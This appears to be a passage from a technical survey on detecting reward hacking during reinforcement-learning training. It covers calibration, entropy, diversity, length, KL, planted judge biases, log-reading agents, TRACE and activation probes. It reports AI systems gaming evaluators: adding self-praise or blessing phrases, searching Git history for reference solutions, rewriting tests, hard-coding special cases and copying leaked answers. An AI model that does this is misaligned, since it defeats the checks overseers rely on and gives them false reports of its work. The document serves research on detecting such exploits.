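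Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models are a cause of overconfidence. They added a high confidence score to one copy of a reply and a low score to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the reply. Policies trained on such rewards generally became more accurate, but their stated confidence became less reliable.

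Claiming certainty to get a higher score from a reward model is a form of evaluator exploitation, so a rise in stated confidence without a matching rise in accuracy is direct evidence of it. This check is of little use for detecting other exploits, because a policy that learns to pad its answers or avoid difficult edits doesn't necessarily become more confident.

Confidence also rises when the reward is correct. Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with verified answers. Its average confidence, measured from its output probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its positive calibration error on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even as it became better at mathematics. A right-or-wrong reward encourages this because it is highest when the model puts all its probability on a correct answer, and it gives no credit for expressing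 uncertainty. An alarm based on the model's overconfidence would have gone off during this successful run.

Ordinary training of this kind is unlikely to correct the problem later. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that a base model already gave nearly all its sampled answers high confidence, so there were no well-calibrated ones for the reward to reinforce. Rewarding calibration directly does work. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, and adding a reward for accurate confidence estimates improved it. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training agents to predict their own failures reduced their ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. But if an exploitable evaluator decides which answers count as correct, such training teaches the policy to predict the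 evaluator's verdict, so its confidence can't serve as an independent check.

Only Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, directly tested whether a harmful reward damages the policy's calibration. Sahoo rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for sounding certain. After 750 steps, its expected calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the title overstates the result. Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, since the original model tended to correct the planted answers. The test questions also had no planted wrong answers, so the model could have become more sycophantic without its calibration on them changing.

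### Training on the model's own confidence

Some developers train a policy without an outside evaluator by rewarding the policy for being confident. In majority voting, the policy answers each question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. The average reward is then the share of answers that match, which is one measure of the policy's confidence.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why this sharpens whatever the model already believed. If a share p of its answers agree with the majority, one round of training can raise that share to at most

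p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, a share of 60% can rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. If the majority answer is right, the policy improves. If it is wrong, the chance of a correct answer falls from at most 40% to 3%, and the reward rises by exactly the same amount.

When He and colleagues trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer at first worked as well as training on the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable runs collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. Under the default settings, seven models lasted between 34 and 383 steps before the reward had almost stopped tracking whether answers were correct. In another experiment, training on only 32 or 128 problems avoided a collapse for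 all 600 steps, probably because it changed the policy less.

He et al. attribute the differences between models to how well their initial confidence matched correctness, but they inferred this from the collapses. Measuring calibration before such training begins would help show whether it predicts the collapses. During training, measuring the calibration gap adds little to comparing proxy and gold scores, because the proxy score is already the policy's confidence.

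### Whether calibration moves first

None of these studies shows calibration changing before exploitation, and none reports a lead time. Sahoo compared models only at the end of training. Fu and colleagues arranged their results by score, not by training step. Their finding that predictions fail above 0.8 suggests that calibration might worsen while quality is still rising, but it doesn't establish the order of events. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs, the policy never exploited the judge.

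He et al. describe the reward's accuracy and the policy's accuracy as falling together, without saying which fell first. They also report on a model that learned arithmetic puzzles by checking its own solutions. Around step 200, its checks became less accurate, which He et al. attribute to the policy beginning to exploit them. The checks then recovered, and the policy's true success rate rose throughout, so stopping at the first drop would have ended a good run.

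A proper test could use existing methods. Fu and colleagues evaluated ten checkpoints in each run and already had the predicted and judged win rates. Measuring the top band's error at each checkpoint, with onset defined in advance, would show whether that error changes before the win rate falls. Until someone does this, the evidence better supports using top-band calibration to find exploitation while it is still rare than to predict it.

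### Innocent reasons for a shift

Harder prompts can make an evaluator overconfident without any exploitation. Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated their training using only problems that the policy usually failed. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers that it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout, and the policy still improved on other problems. The judge had been calibrated on a mixture of easier and harder problems, so its probabilities were too high for this harder set. A gap between confidence and accuracy that jumps when new prompts arrive and then stays steady points to this cause.

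A change in answer format can affect the policy's calibration in the same way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence by asking models the same question repeatedly and grouping answers with the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Calibration may therefore worsen when an operator starts asking for written reasoning, even without retraining.

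Sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, also affects how confident a model looks. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, halving the temperature squares both and rescales them to 69% and 31%, but the preferred answer stays the same. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks, which means much of the apparent miscalibration was a uniform sharpening of the model's probabilities.

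To check whether measurement conditions caused the gap between confidence and accuracy, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same prompts, with the same format and temperature. If the gap disappears, the conditions caused it. If it remains, the operator can try correcting it with a single temperature adjustment across all outputs. If that works, the cause is probably general sharpening, which successful training also produces. Any gap that remains in particular tasks or in the highest confidence band is worth auditing.

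## Tracking output diversity, length and distance from the starting model

An auditor who grades replies one at a time can't see that the model now gives everyone much the same reply. *Evaluation Blindness* describes how, in reinforcement learning, the range of outputs can shrink while the reward improves, the KL divergence levels off and every output scores well. Measuring diversity requires many outputs, but diversity, length and KL divergence can all be measured without labels, so an operator can check all three on every checkpoint. The results are harder to interpret, because successful training changes all three too.

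### Measuring variety

Token entropy measures how undecided the policy is about the next token. If the policy gives token v the probability p(v), then

H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and the result is in nats. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split gives 0.33, and certainty gives zero. Operators usually average this over all the tokens in a reply. *EDIS* (2026) points out that the average discards the rises and falls within a reply, which can help to distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect.

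Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number. "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed" contain six pairs of adjacent words. Both contain "the shop" and "shop is", so there are only four different pairs, and distinct-2 is 4/6, or 0.67. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so the ratio falls as replies get longer. A corrected version divides instead by the number of different sequences expected at that length.

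Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning rather than wording. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction as vectors. The operator averages this similarity over every pair of answers and subtracts the result from 1 to get the distance.

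Measured diversity depends on which answers the operator compares. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) generated 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They measured diversity within a prompt by comparing its 16 replies, then averaging over prompts, and diversity across prompts by taking one reply per prompt and comparing those replies.

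If a policy tells the same joke whenever it is asked for one, diversity falls among its replies to that prompt. A stock closing phrase is easier to detect by comparing replies to different prompts, because replies on different subjects normally share few long word sequences. A few words at the end of a long reply may barely affect embedding distance, so it helps to calculate distinct-n on the final sentences alone.

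Measures of word-pair diversity can still miss rare exploits. If 3% of 100-word replies end with the same four words, that phrase accounts for only about 0.1% of all word pairs. Meta's needless goodbyes, which appeared in fewer than 3% of replies, would have barely changed the overall measure.

### Why variety falls

Training makes a model produce more of whatever its evaluator overrates. If a reward model overrates lists, the model starts writing lists where it might have written stories or plain paragraphs, and the diversity of its outputs eventually falls.

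Entropy can rise at first. In the earlier example of a plain and a flattering reply, the starting model flattered 10% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats over the two replies. Entropy rises to 0.69 when flattery reaches 50%, then returns to 0.33 at 90%, even though the model now usually flatters. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that coding agents searched a project's Git history for the reference solution instead of solving the problem. Entropy rose in the training runs the paper compares, including the one with the best validation score. An operator who watches only for falling entropy could therefore miss an exploit while it is spreading.

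Diversity also falls when the reward is right. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the standard goal of maximising the average reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average. In their idealised model, the probability of answer A relative to answer B changes at the rate

d/dt ln(p_A / p_B) = p_A × advantage_A − p_B × advantage_B

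Suppose A and B are equally good and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The policy outputs A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.10 − 0.06, which is positive, so A gains on B only because it was already more common. Its larger share then makes its next update larger.

Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable. In this example it could take a very long time, because the advantages of A and B shrink towards zero as the wrong answer disappears. But they also observed collapse in practice when they trained a policy to move around a grid with four equally rewarding regions. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that scores each output relative to others in the same group. The policy ended up in only one region, even though the reward was correct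 and training included a bonus for entropy. When they divided each reward by how often that outcome had occurred in the group, the policy visited all four. They add that a KL penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse without removing it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

The narrowing can also spread beyond the questions that cause it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning gave fewer different answers than their base model even to questions they had not yet solved, where there was no successful answer for training to favour.

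### Where post-training loses variety

Kirk and colleagues provided early systematic evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reduce output diversity. They compared models with 7 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and after further training with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning made summaries of the same Reddit post much less diverse and summaries of different posts slightly less diverse. GPT-4, acting as a judge, still preferred the resulting summaries. A stronger KL penalty did not restore the diversity, and it lowered diversity among summaries of the same post. In initial tests on general instructions, the models did not differ meaningfully on the diversity measures, which Kirk and colleagues suspected were better suited to short outputs than long ones.

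*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity stage by stage. It tests 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks with 16 replies per prompt. The Think models learn to reason before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change in embedding distance between replies to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

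| | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, which probably explains its steep early loss of diversity. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some diversity by training on examples from more sources. In a retraining loop, a change in the fine-tuning data could therefore affect diversity more than the reinforcement learning does. An operator who doesn't record such changes could easily blame the evaluator for the result.

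The RL-Zero models' outputs were more diverse than Think's but less accurate. RL-Zero models answered 50–61% of school mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

An operator who tracks only one measure of diversity can miss a decline that another would show. On story prompts, Think's corrected distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its wording had become more varied, but its stories had become more similar.

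Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To measure how much, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated embedding distance on correct answers alone. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83% of the fall remained, compared with less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where most of the apparent narrowing therefore came from the removal of wrong answers. Any operator with automatic correctness checks can make the same comparison, but it works less well when the policy is exploiting those checks, because some answers marked correct will be wrong.

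### Entropy and what the model can still learn

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often reduces entropy very quickly. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on training runs for 11 models from four families, using three different algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. An alarm for rapid entropy loss would have gone off while the models were improving fastest.

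The relationship between entropy H and validation performance R closely followed

R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When entropy runs out, H is zero and performance can't exceed b − a. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%.

That ceiling applies only if developers do nothing to preserve entropy. Cui and colleagues found that a small fraction of tokens causes most of the drop in entropy, and they restricted the updates on those tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in the verl training library, reports that this kept entropy more than ten times higher than its plateau in ordinary training. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.8 for ordinary training.

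An operator could fit the formula to early checkpoints, using gold scores for R, and watch for entropy that keeps falling without the expected improvement. This would probably be more useful than tracking entropy alone, but it would need labels. Cui and colleagues worked with verifiable answers, so their results don't show whether the check would detect exploitation.

Entropy may also indicate whether reinforcement learning is worth starting. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, an ICML workshop paper, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model for 1 to 5.8 passes through the same examples. They then trained each version for 400 steps with GRPO, using unit tests as the reward, and ran the whole experiment with three random seeds.

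Longer fine-tuning raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. During reinforcement learning, the chance of solving a problem within ten attempts peaked at 80.6% for the least fine-tuned version and 48.1% for the most fine-tuned. Across the 15 runs, this peak had a rank correlation of 0.69 with starting entropy and −0.75 with starting success rate. Choosing the version with the highest starting success rate, as is usual, would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lowest peak.

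The explanation lies in how GRPO learns. Each group contained eight attempts at a problem, and a group in which all eight pass or all eight fail provides no signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a group is

(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸

which exceeds one half when p is below 8.3%. In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned version had fallen to 2% by step 200, so about 85% of its groups taught it nothing. A second coding model, with 6.7 billion parameters, started at 35–41% and improved slightly at every level of fine-tuning.

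The evidence for using entropy as an alarm is weaker than it looks from these numbers. A limit of 0.18 nats flagged three of the five versions in the same run used to set the limit. Those three included the version Aphale and Liu ended up recommending, but not the second-worst version. The difference in outcomes also shrank in a more precise evaluation after training, which used 128 attempts per problem instead of 20. The least fine-tuned version scored 59.7% and the most fine-tuned scored 55.3%. Artificially raising entropy with label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over all tokens, made the outcome worse. The resulting model had a 60% success rate before reinforcement learning and the lowest peak of any run afterwards.

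Low entropy here was a sign that a model would stop learning, not that it would exploit its tests. *SimHack* (2026) argues that the starting policy alone isn't enough to predict when reward hacking will begin. A policy that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit and amplify it quickly, depending on the rest of the training setup. *What Broke & Why* also separates the two problems in its troubleshooting guide. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma first checks entropy, the spread of rewards and length. When the reward rises while evaluation results fall, he first checks the components of the reward and audits the model's behaviour.

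An entropy alarm also doesn't independently confirm a calibration alarm. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe entropy collapse goes with worse calibration. If both alarms are triggered in the same round, ordinary sharpening may have caused both.

### Training on the model's own outputs

A model can lose variety just by learning from its own outputs, even without any reward. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. If someone rolls it ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match the results, it will never roll a 2 again. With ten rolls of a fair die, the chance of missing at least one number is about 73%.

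Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed the effect in a language model with 125 million parameters in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and continued for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. The first model scored 34, and training on generated text raised this by 20 to 28 points. Rare kinds of text disappeared first. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

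In reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. But it measured collapse as a continuing rise in test error, so a model could avoid collapse by this measure and still lose some variety. The paper also did not study data filtered by people, as in training on human feedback, and left this to future work. Like Hardt's theorem, it therefore gives less assurance about loops that keep only high-scoring replies.

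*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models learned to write logical expressions. More of the expressions were correct over the early generations, but their variety fell steadily and approached zero within 50 generations. Keeping or adding real data slowed the loss but did not prevent it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that mixing in generated data is safe only below a limit that depends on the task, and that performance on rare subjects declines early. An operator should therefore track uncommon kinds of request separately, because an average over all traffic will hide a decline in them.

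The patterns that survive can help distinguish this kind of loss from exploitation. Copying tends to preserve whatever was already common, while exploitation favours whatever scores well. The operator can score outputs from an early version with the current evaluator, then compare the patterns that have since disappeared with those that have spread. If the two groups score about the same, copying is the more likely cause. If the patterns that spread score much higher, training probably selected them, and auditors can judge whether they deserved the higher scores.

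### Length

Tracking length reveals padding, needless lists and repeated caveats. It can also reveal replies that are too short, as with the policy that learned to write short summaries because they contained fewer facts to get wrong. The operator should record the whole distribution of lengths, since a few very long replies can raise the average while most replies stay the same length.

Longer responses can be a sign of progress. In the runs described in verl's guide, response length rose steadily while performance on test problems stayed above that of ordinary training. The training algorithm can also lengthen outputs by itself. Verma notes that GRPO is biased towards longer outputs, and that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, removes this bias. An operator who sees length rise should therefore check whether the algorithm has changed before blaming the evaluator.

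A padding test measures how much the evaluator rewards length. Suppose average replies have grown from 200 to 260 words and the average score has risen by 0.5. The operator adds 60 words of repetition to a sample of old replies and scores them again. If their scores rise by 0.3, length alone could explain more than half of the gain. If their scores fall, the evaluator is not rewarding padding, though it could still overrate the material that the policy adds.

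### Distance from the starting model

KL divergence is the broadest of these measurements because it registers any change in the policy's probabilities, including changes that don't affect diversity or length. When flattery rises from 10% to 90% in the two-reply example, entropy ends at its original value, but the KL divergence from the starting model reaches 1.76 nats. A rise in KL divergence doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

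The operator estimates KL divergence from the starting model by sampling replies from the current model and averaging ln p(y) − ln q(y), where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to reply y. Longer replies raise the total. At 0.05 nats per token, a 400-token reply contributes 20 nats and an 800-token reply contributes 40. Reporting KL per token as well shows whether the model has changed its choices or is just writing more.

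When a model is retrained repeatedly, KL divergence needs a fixed early version as its reference, as does any check for gradual drift. Suppose the share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 20%, then 35%, then 50%. KL never exceeds about 0.06 nats between consecutive rounds, but it reaches 0.51 nats when the last round is compared with the first version.

### Comparing with a healthy run

All these measurements change during successful training too, so they should be compared with those from a run in which the gold reference score kept improving. That run should have the same starting model and similar training data. As in the calibration checks, the prompts, sampling temperature and length limit must match. Runs learn at different speeds, so it is better to compare checkpoints with equal gains in proxy score than checkpoints at the same step.

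For tasks with reliable correctness checks, an operator could train a second copy on those checks alone. Sinha and colleagues' result implies that this copy will lose variety too, so any additional loss in the production model needs another explanation. Most operators will find it cheaper to compare against past rounds that audits have cleared. In this invented example, the weekly assistant has eight such rounds, all with similar gains in proxy score.

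| Measurement | Change per round in healthy rounds | Change this round |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (nats) | −0.03 to +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Embedding distance within prompts | −0.010 to +0.005 | −0.008 |
| Embedding distance across prompts | −0.004 to +0.004 | −0.003 |
| Distinct-4 of final sentences, across prompts | −0.02 to +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Average length (words) | −5 to +12 | +9 |
| KL from the first version (nats per token) | +0.002 to +0.006 | +0.005 |

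Entropy and diversity within prompts fell this week, and length and KL rose, but all four changes were normal for this assistant. Only the replies' final sentences fall outside their usual range. The operator can list the most common endings, find the phrase that has spread, and score the same replies with and without it. A large difference in scores would mean the evaluator is rewarding the phrase. If the scores barely differ, the phrase may have come from somewhere else, such as a new batch of fine-tuning examples.

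## Looking for the exploit itself in outputs, training logs and internal activity

A fall in diversity or a rise in length shows that a policy's outputs have changed, but not what the policy is doing. Cursor was already counting edits, so it could see its model avoiding them. When developers don't know what to count, they can search for the exploit in the outputs and training logs, look for signs of it in the policy's internal activity, or estimate which exploits are likely to appear later. Estimation can give the earliest warning, but it also depends most on knowing the exploit in advance.

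### Planting a bias and waiting for the policy to find it

Wang, Hao and colleagues could date the onset of exploitation because they had planted the bias themselves, using a system called CHERRL. One AI judge graded each answer against a written rubric, and a second checked for a single irrelevant feature, such as an answer that praises itself. The policy trained on

score = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

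The rubric score served as the gold reference. It lacks the planted bias but may have others.

The team planted four preferences, one per run: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a rigid output format. They tested each on two tasks (following detailed instructions and answering health questions), using a 4-billion-parameter policy and 27-billion-parameter judges. Six of the eight runs ended in exploitation. The exceptions were blessing phrases in the instruction task and the rigid format in the health task, perhaps because the policy rarely produced them there.

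The exploits damaged the policies. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the health policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bias raised it to 47.4. A general benchmark could miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the instruction policy that learned self-praise scored 10.5 and the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5, so an operator who chose between them on that benchmark would have released the damaged one.

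Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the run. To explain this variation, the team examined the first 60 steps, before any run had begun to exploit its judge. They used an odds ratio to measure whether each feature tended to accompany success. A feature's odds are the share of answers with it divided by the share without it, and the odds ratio is its odds among successful answers divided by its odds among unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. If self-praise appears in 20% of successful answers (odds of 0.25) and 30% of unsuccessful ones (odds of 0.43), the ratio is 0.58.

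| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio in first 60 steps | Onset | Date from log-reading agent | Date from single-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Output format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
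| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The three features with the highest ratios took over first, probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features unrelated to its success. The rank correlation between the ratio and onset is −0.83, but six runs are too few to rule out chance, and the two lowest ratios are both for self-praise.

An operator could calculate this ratio for many simple features at the start of a run, using audits to decide which answers succeeded. Good habits also accompany success, so a high ratio is not evidence of a fault and only helps the operator choose which features to count from then on. The ratio may also be available only late in an exploit's development, since blessing phrases took over in the health task eight steps after the 60-step window closed.

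Exploits that are harder to produce seem to spread more slowly after onset. In five of the six runs, use of the planted feature rose by at least 40% over the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the output format, which the untrained policy produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Operators will therefore usually have less time to respond when an exploit is easy to produce.

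### Reading the training log

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could work out from an ordinary training log when the exploit began. The agent saw the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the separate rubric score or the planted preference. It compared early outputs with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, counted that feature across the log and narrowed down when it began to rise sharply.

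The best version of the agent found all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the output-format run, whose onset depends heavily on the thresholds chosen. The single-step monitors, which judged each output without comparing it with earlier ones, missed three onsets, and showing them the score didn't help. A single blessing at the end of a health answer looks like politeness, so noticing that nearly every answer now has one requires comparing outputs over time.

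Most of the advantage probably came from reading the whole log. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, also detected exploitation in all six runs with each of the four models it was tested with. Its estimates of when exploitation began were less reliable. For example, with one model it placed the onset of self-praise in the health task at step 158 instead of 460.

The agent investigated the run after it had finished, rather than monitoring it for early warnings. By then the exploit was common, and the agent could compare early outputs with late ones. An operator could rerun the agent at every checkpoint, but nobody yet knows how soon after onset it would detect an exploit. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because all six runs in the comparison contained an exploit. The single-step monitor, for example, raised an alarm at step 332, and the exploit took over at step 478.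 That alarm could have been a real early warning or a mistake, and the scoring counts it as an error of 146 steps.

Nobody told the agent which feature to look for, so it could in principle find an exploit that nobody has listed. The test was easier than finding such an exploit, because each run had one planted preference of a kind that researchers already knew, and the agent's tools included checks for typical judge biases. A real judge has many overlapping biases, and Wang, Hao and colleagues left combinations of biases for later work.

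*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool for comparing sets of runs without starting from a hypothesis. It groups an AI agent's individual actions by similarity and shows which kinds are more common in one set than in another. Its developers compared about 7,000 actions that GPT-5 took on ordinary programming tasks with about 26,000 on tasks it could pass only by cheating. Several separate tricks stood out in the second set, including rewriting the tests and adding special cases to satisfy them.

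The researchers knew that the second set would contain cheating, so this was a rediscovery. In a retraining loop, an operator could compare the current version's actions with those of an early version. The tool would show harmless changes as well as exploits, and someone would have to judge each group.

### How little reasoning the reward requires

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. But the reasoning may look sound even when the answer came from a shortcut. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi et al., 2025) introduced a test called TRACE, which measures how much of the reasoning the model needs to earn its reward. The test is based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem.

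TRACE cuts off a model's reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. In an invented example, an honest model cut off at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning earns average rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. A model that copies a leaked answer earns 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The TRACE score is the area under this curve, which is 0.31 for the honest model and 0.91 for the model that copies. The calculation uses the proxy score and needs no audits.

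The team trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In mathematics, either the prompt contained the answer, disguised as a problem number, or the checker accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution the model was told not to use, or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". The team counted an output as an exploit if it no longer earned the reward once they removed the loophole or, in the leaked-answer cases, replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one.

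The F1 score measures a detection method's accuracy by combining the share of flagged outputs that are exploits with the share of exploits that the method flags. It equals 1 when both are 100%. When a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the model's reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, TRACE reached 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1.

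Across checkpoints taken throughout training, the TRACE score rose sharply when the model began to exploit the leaked answers and stayed flat in a run without the loophole. Reasoning length and KL divergence changed in much the same way in both runs, so neither would have distinguished them. TRACE detected the exploit soon after it started but gave no advance warning.

TRACE can also help find an unlisted loophole. In one run, only about a quarter of the problems had leaked answers. The team split the outputs into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and it correctly identified the problem numbers. It did not find the loophole when the team grouped the outputs by the reasoning monitor's verdicts instead.

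The method depends on the model writing long reasoning because it needs it to reach the answer. One small model learned to earn the "else" reward without writing any reasoning, so there was nothing to cut off. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, so even an honest model may rely little on its reasoning. Training can also make a model keep reasoning after it has the answer, which raises the score without any exploit. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest checking for this by scoring the model on problems known to have no loophole.

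TRACE's alarm threshold is the model's average score before training, so the threshold will be higher if that model already cheats. TRACE is suited to exploits that let a model skip work. It would probably not detect a chatbot that answers properly and then adds a needless goodbye, because the chatbot still has to write the answer.

### Reading the policy's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is exploiting a test. Probes take little compute to run and don't rely on the model describing its behaviour honestly.

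In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then prepared the data for classifiers with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. The monitor averages the classifiers' predictions over a whole response.

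To test the monitor, the researchers fine-tuned further copies on mixtures it had not seen. When only 5% of the examples in the mixture were reward hacking, the monitor's F1 score against GPT-4o's verdicts was 0.76 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.91 for Falcon. Its average warning level generally rose with the share of such examples, which suggests it could track a gradual change.

But these models learned to cheat by imitating supplied examples, and none was exploiting an evaluator during training. The paper's claim of early detection refers to timing within a response. Llama's signal was strongest near the start of its reasoning and Qwen's near the end. Detection within a response could help stop a bad response before it is complete, but it doesn't show that the monitor would warn an operator several checkpoints before exploitation became common.

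The energy-loss finding does come from reinforcement learning. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, studied a model's final layer. They define energy loss as

energy loss = sum of absolute values entering the layer − sum of absolute values leaving it

averaged over the tokens of a response. If the values 2, −3 and 1 enter and 1, −2 and 1 leave, the loss is 6 − 4 = 2. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, energy loss rose gradually during training, and it rose more in responses that GPT-4 classed as exploitative than in normal ones.

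The team also offers an explanation, proving that, up to a certain level, greater energy loss lowers the limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. That fits exploits such as stock warnings and padding, which look much the same whatever the user asked. Above that level, greater energy loss raises the limit, and the effect on relevance remains an open question.

Energy loss shares a weakness with entropy as a warning sign, because both start to change early in training. Miao and colleagues used energy loss to penalize the reward rather than to trigger an alarm, so their work doesn't show how early an alarm would come. They also prove a link between energy loss and output entropy, so alarms based on the two may have the same cause. Calculating energy loss doesn't require a list of exploits, but the evidence that it identifies them relies on GPT-4, which worked from a list of common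 ones.

### Preparing a monitor before the exploit exists

Training a probe usually requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which an operator can't collect from a model that hasn't started to exploit its evaluator. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, avoided this problem by having a separate language model write the examples in advance: solutions that used an exploit, solutions that considered one but rejected it, and honest solutions that never mentioned one. The researchers then fed these texts through a 20-billion-parameter coding model that almost never cheated, and trained their monitor on the resulting activations.

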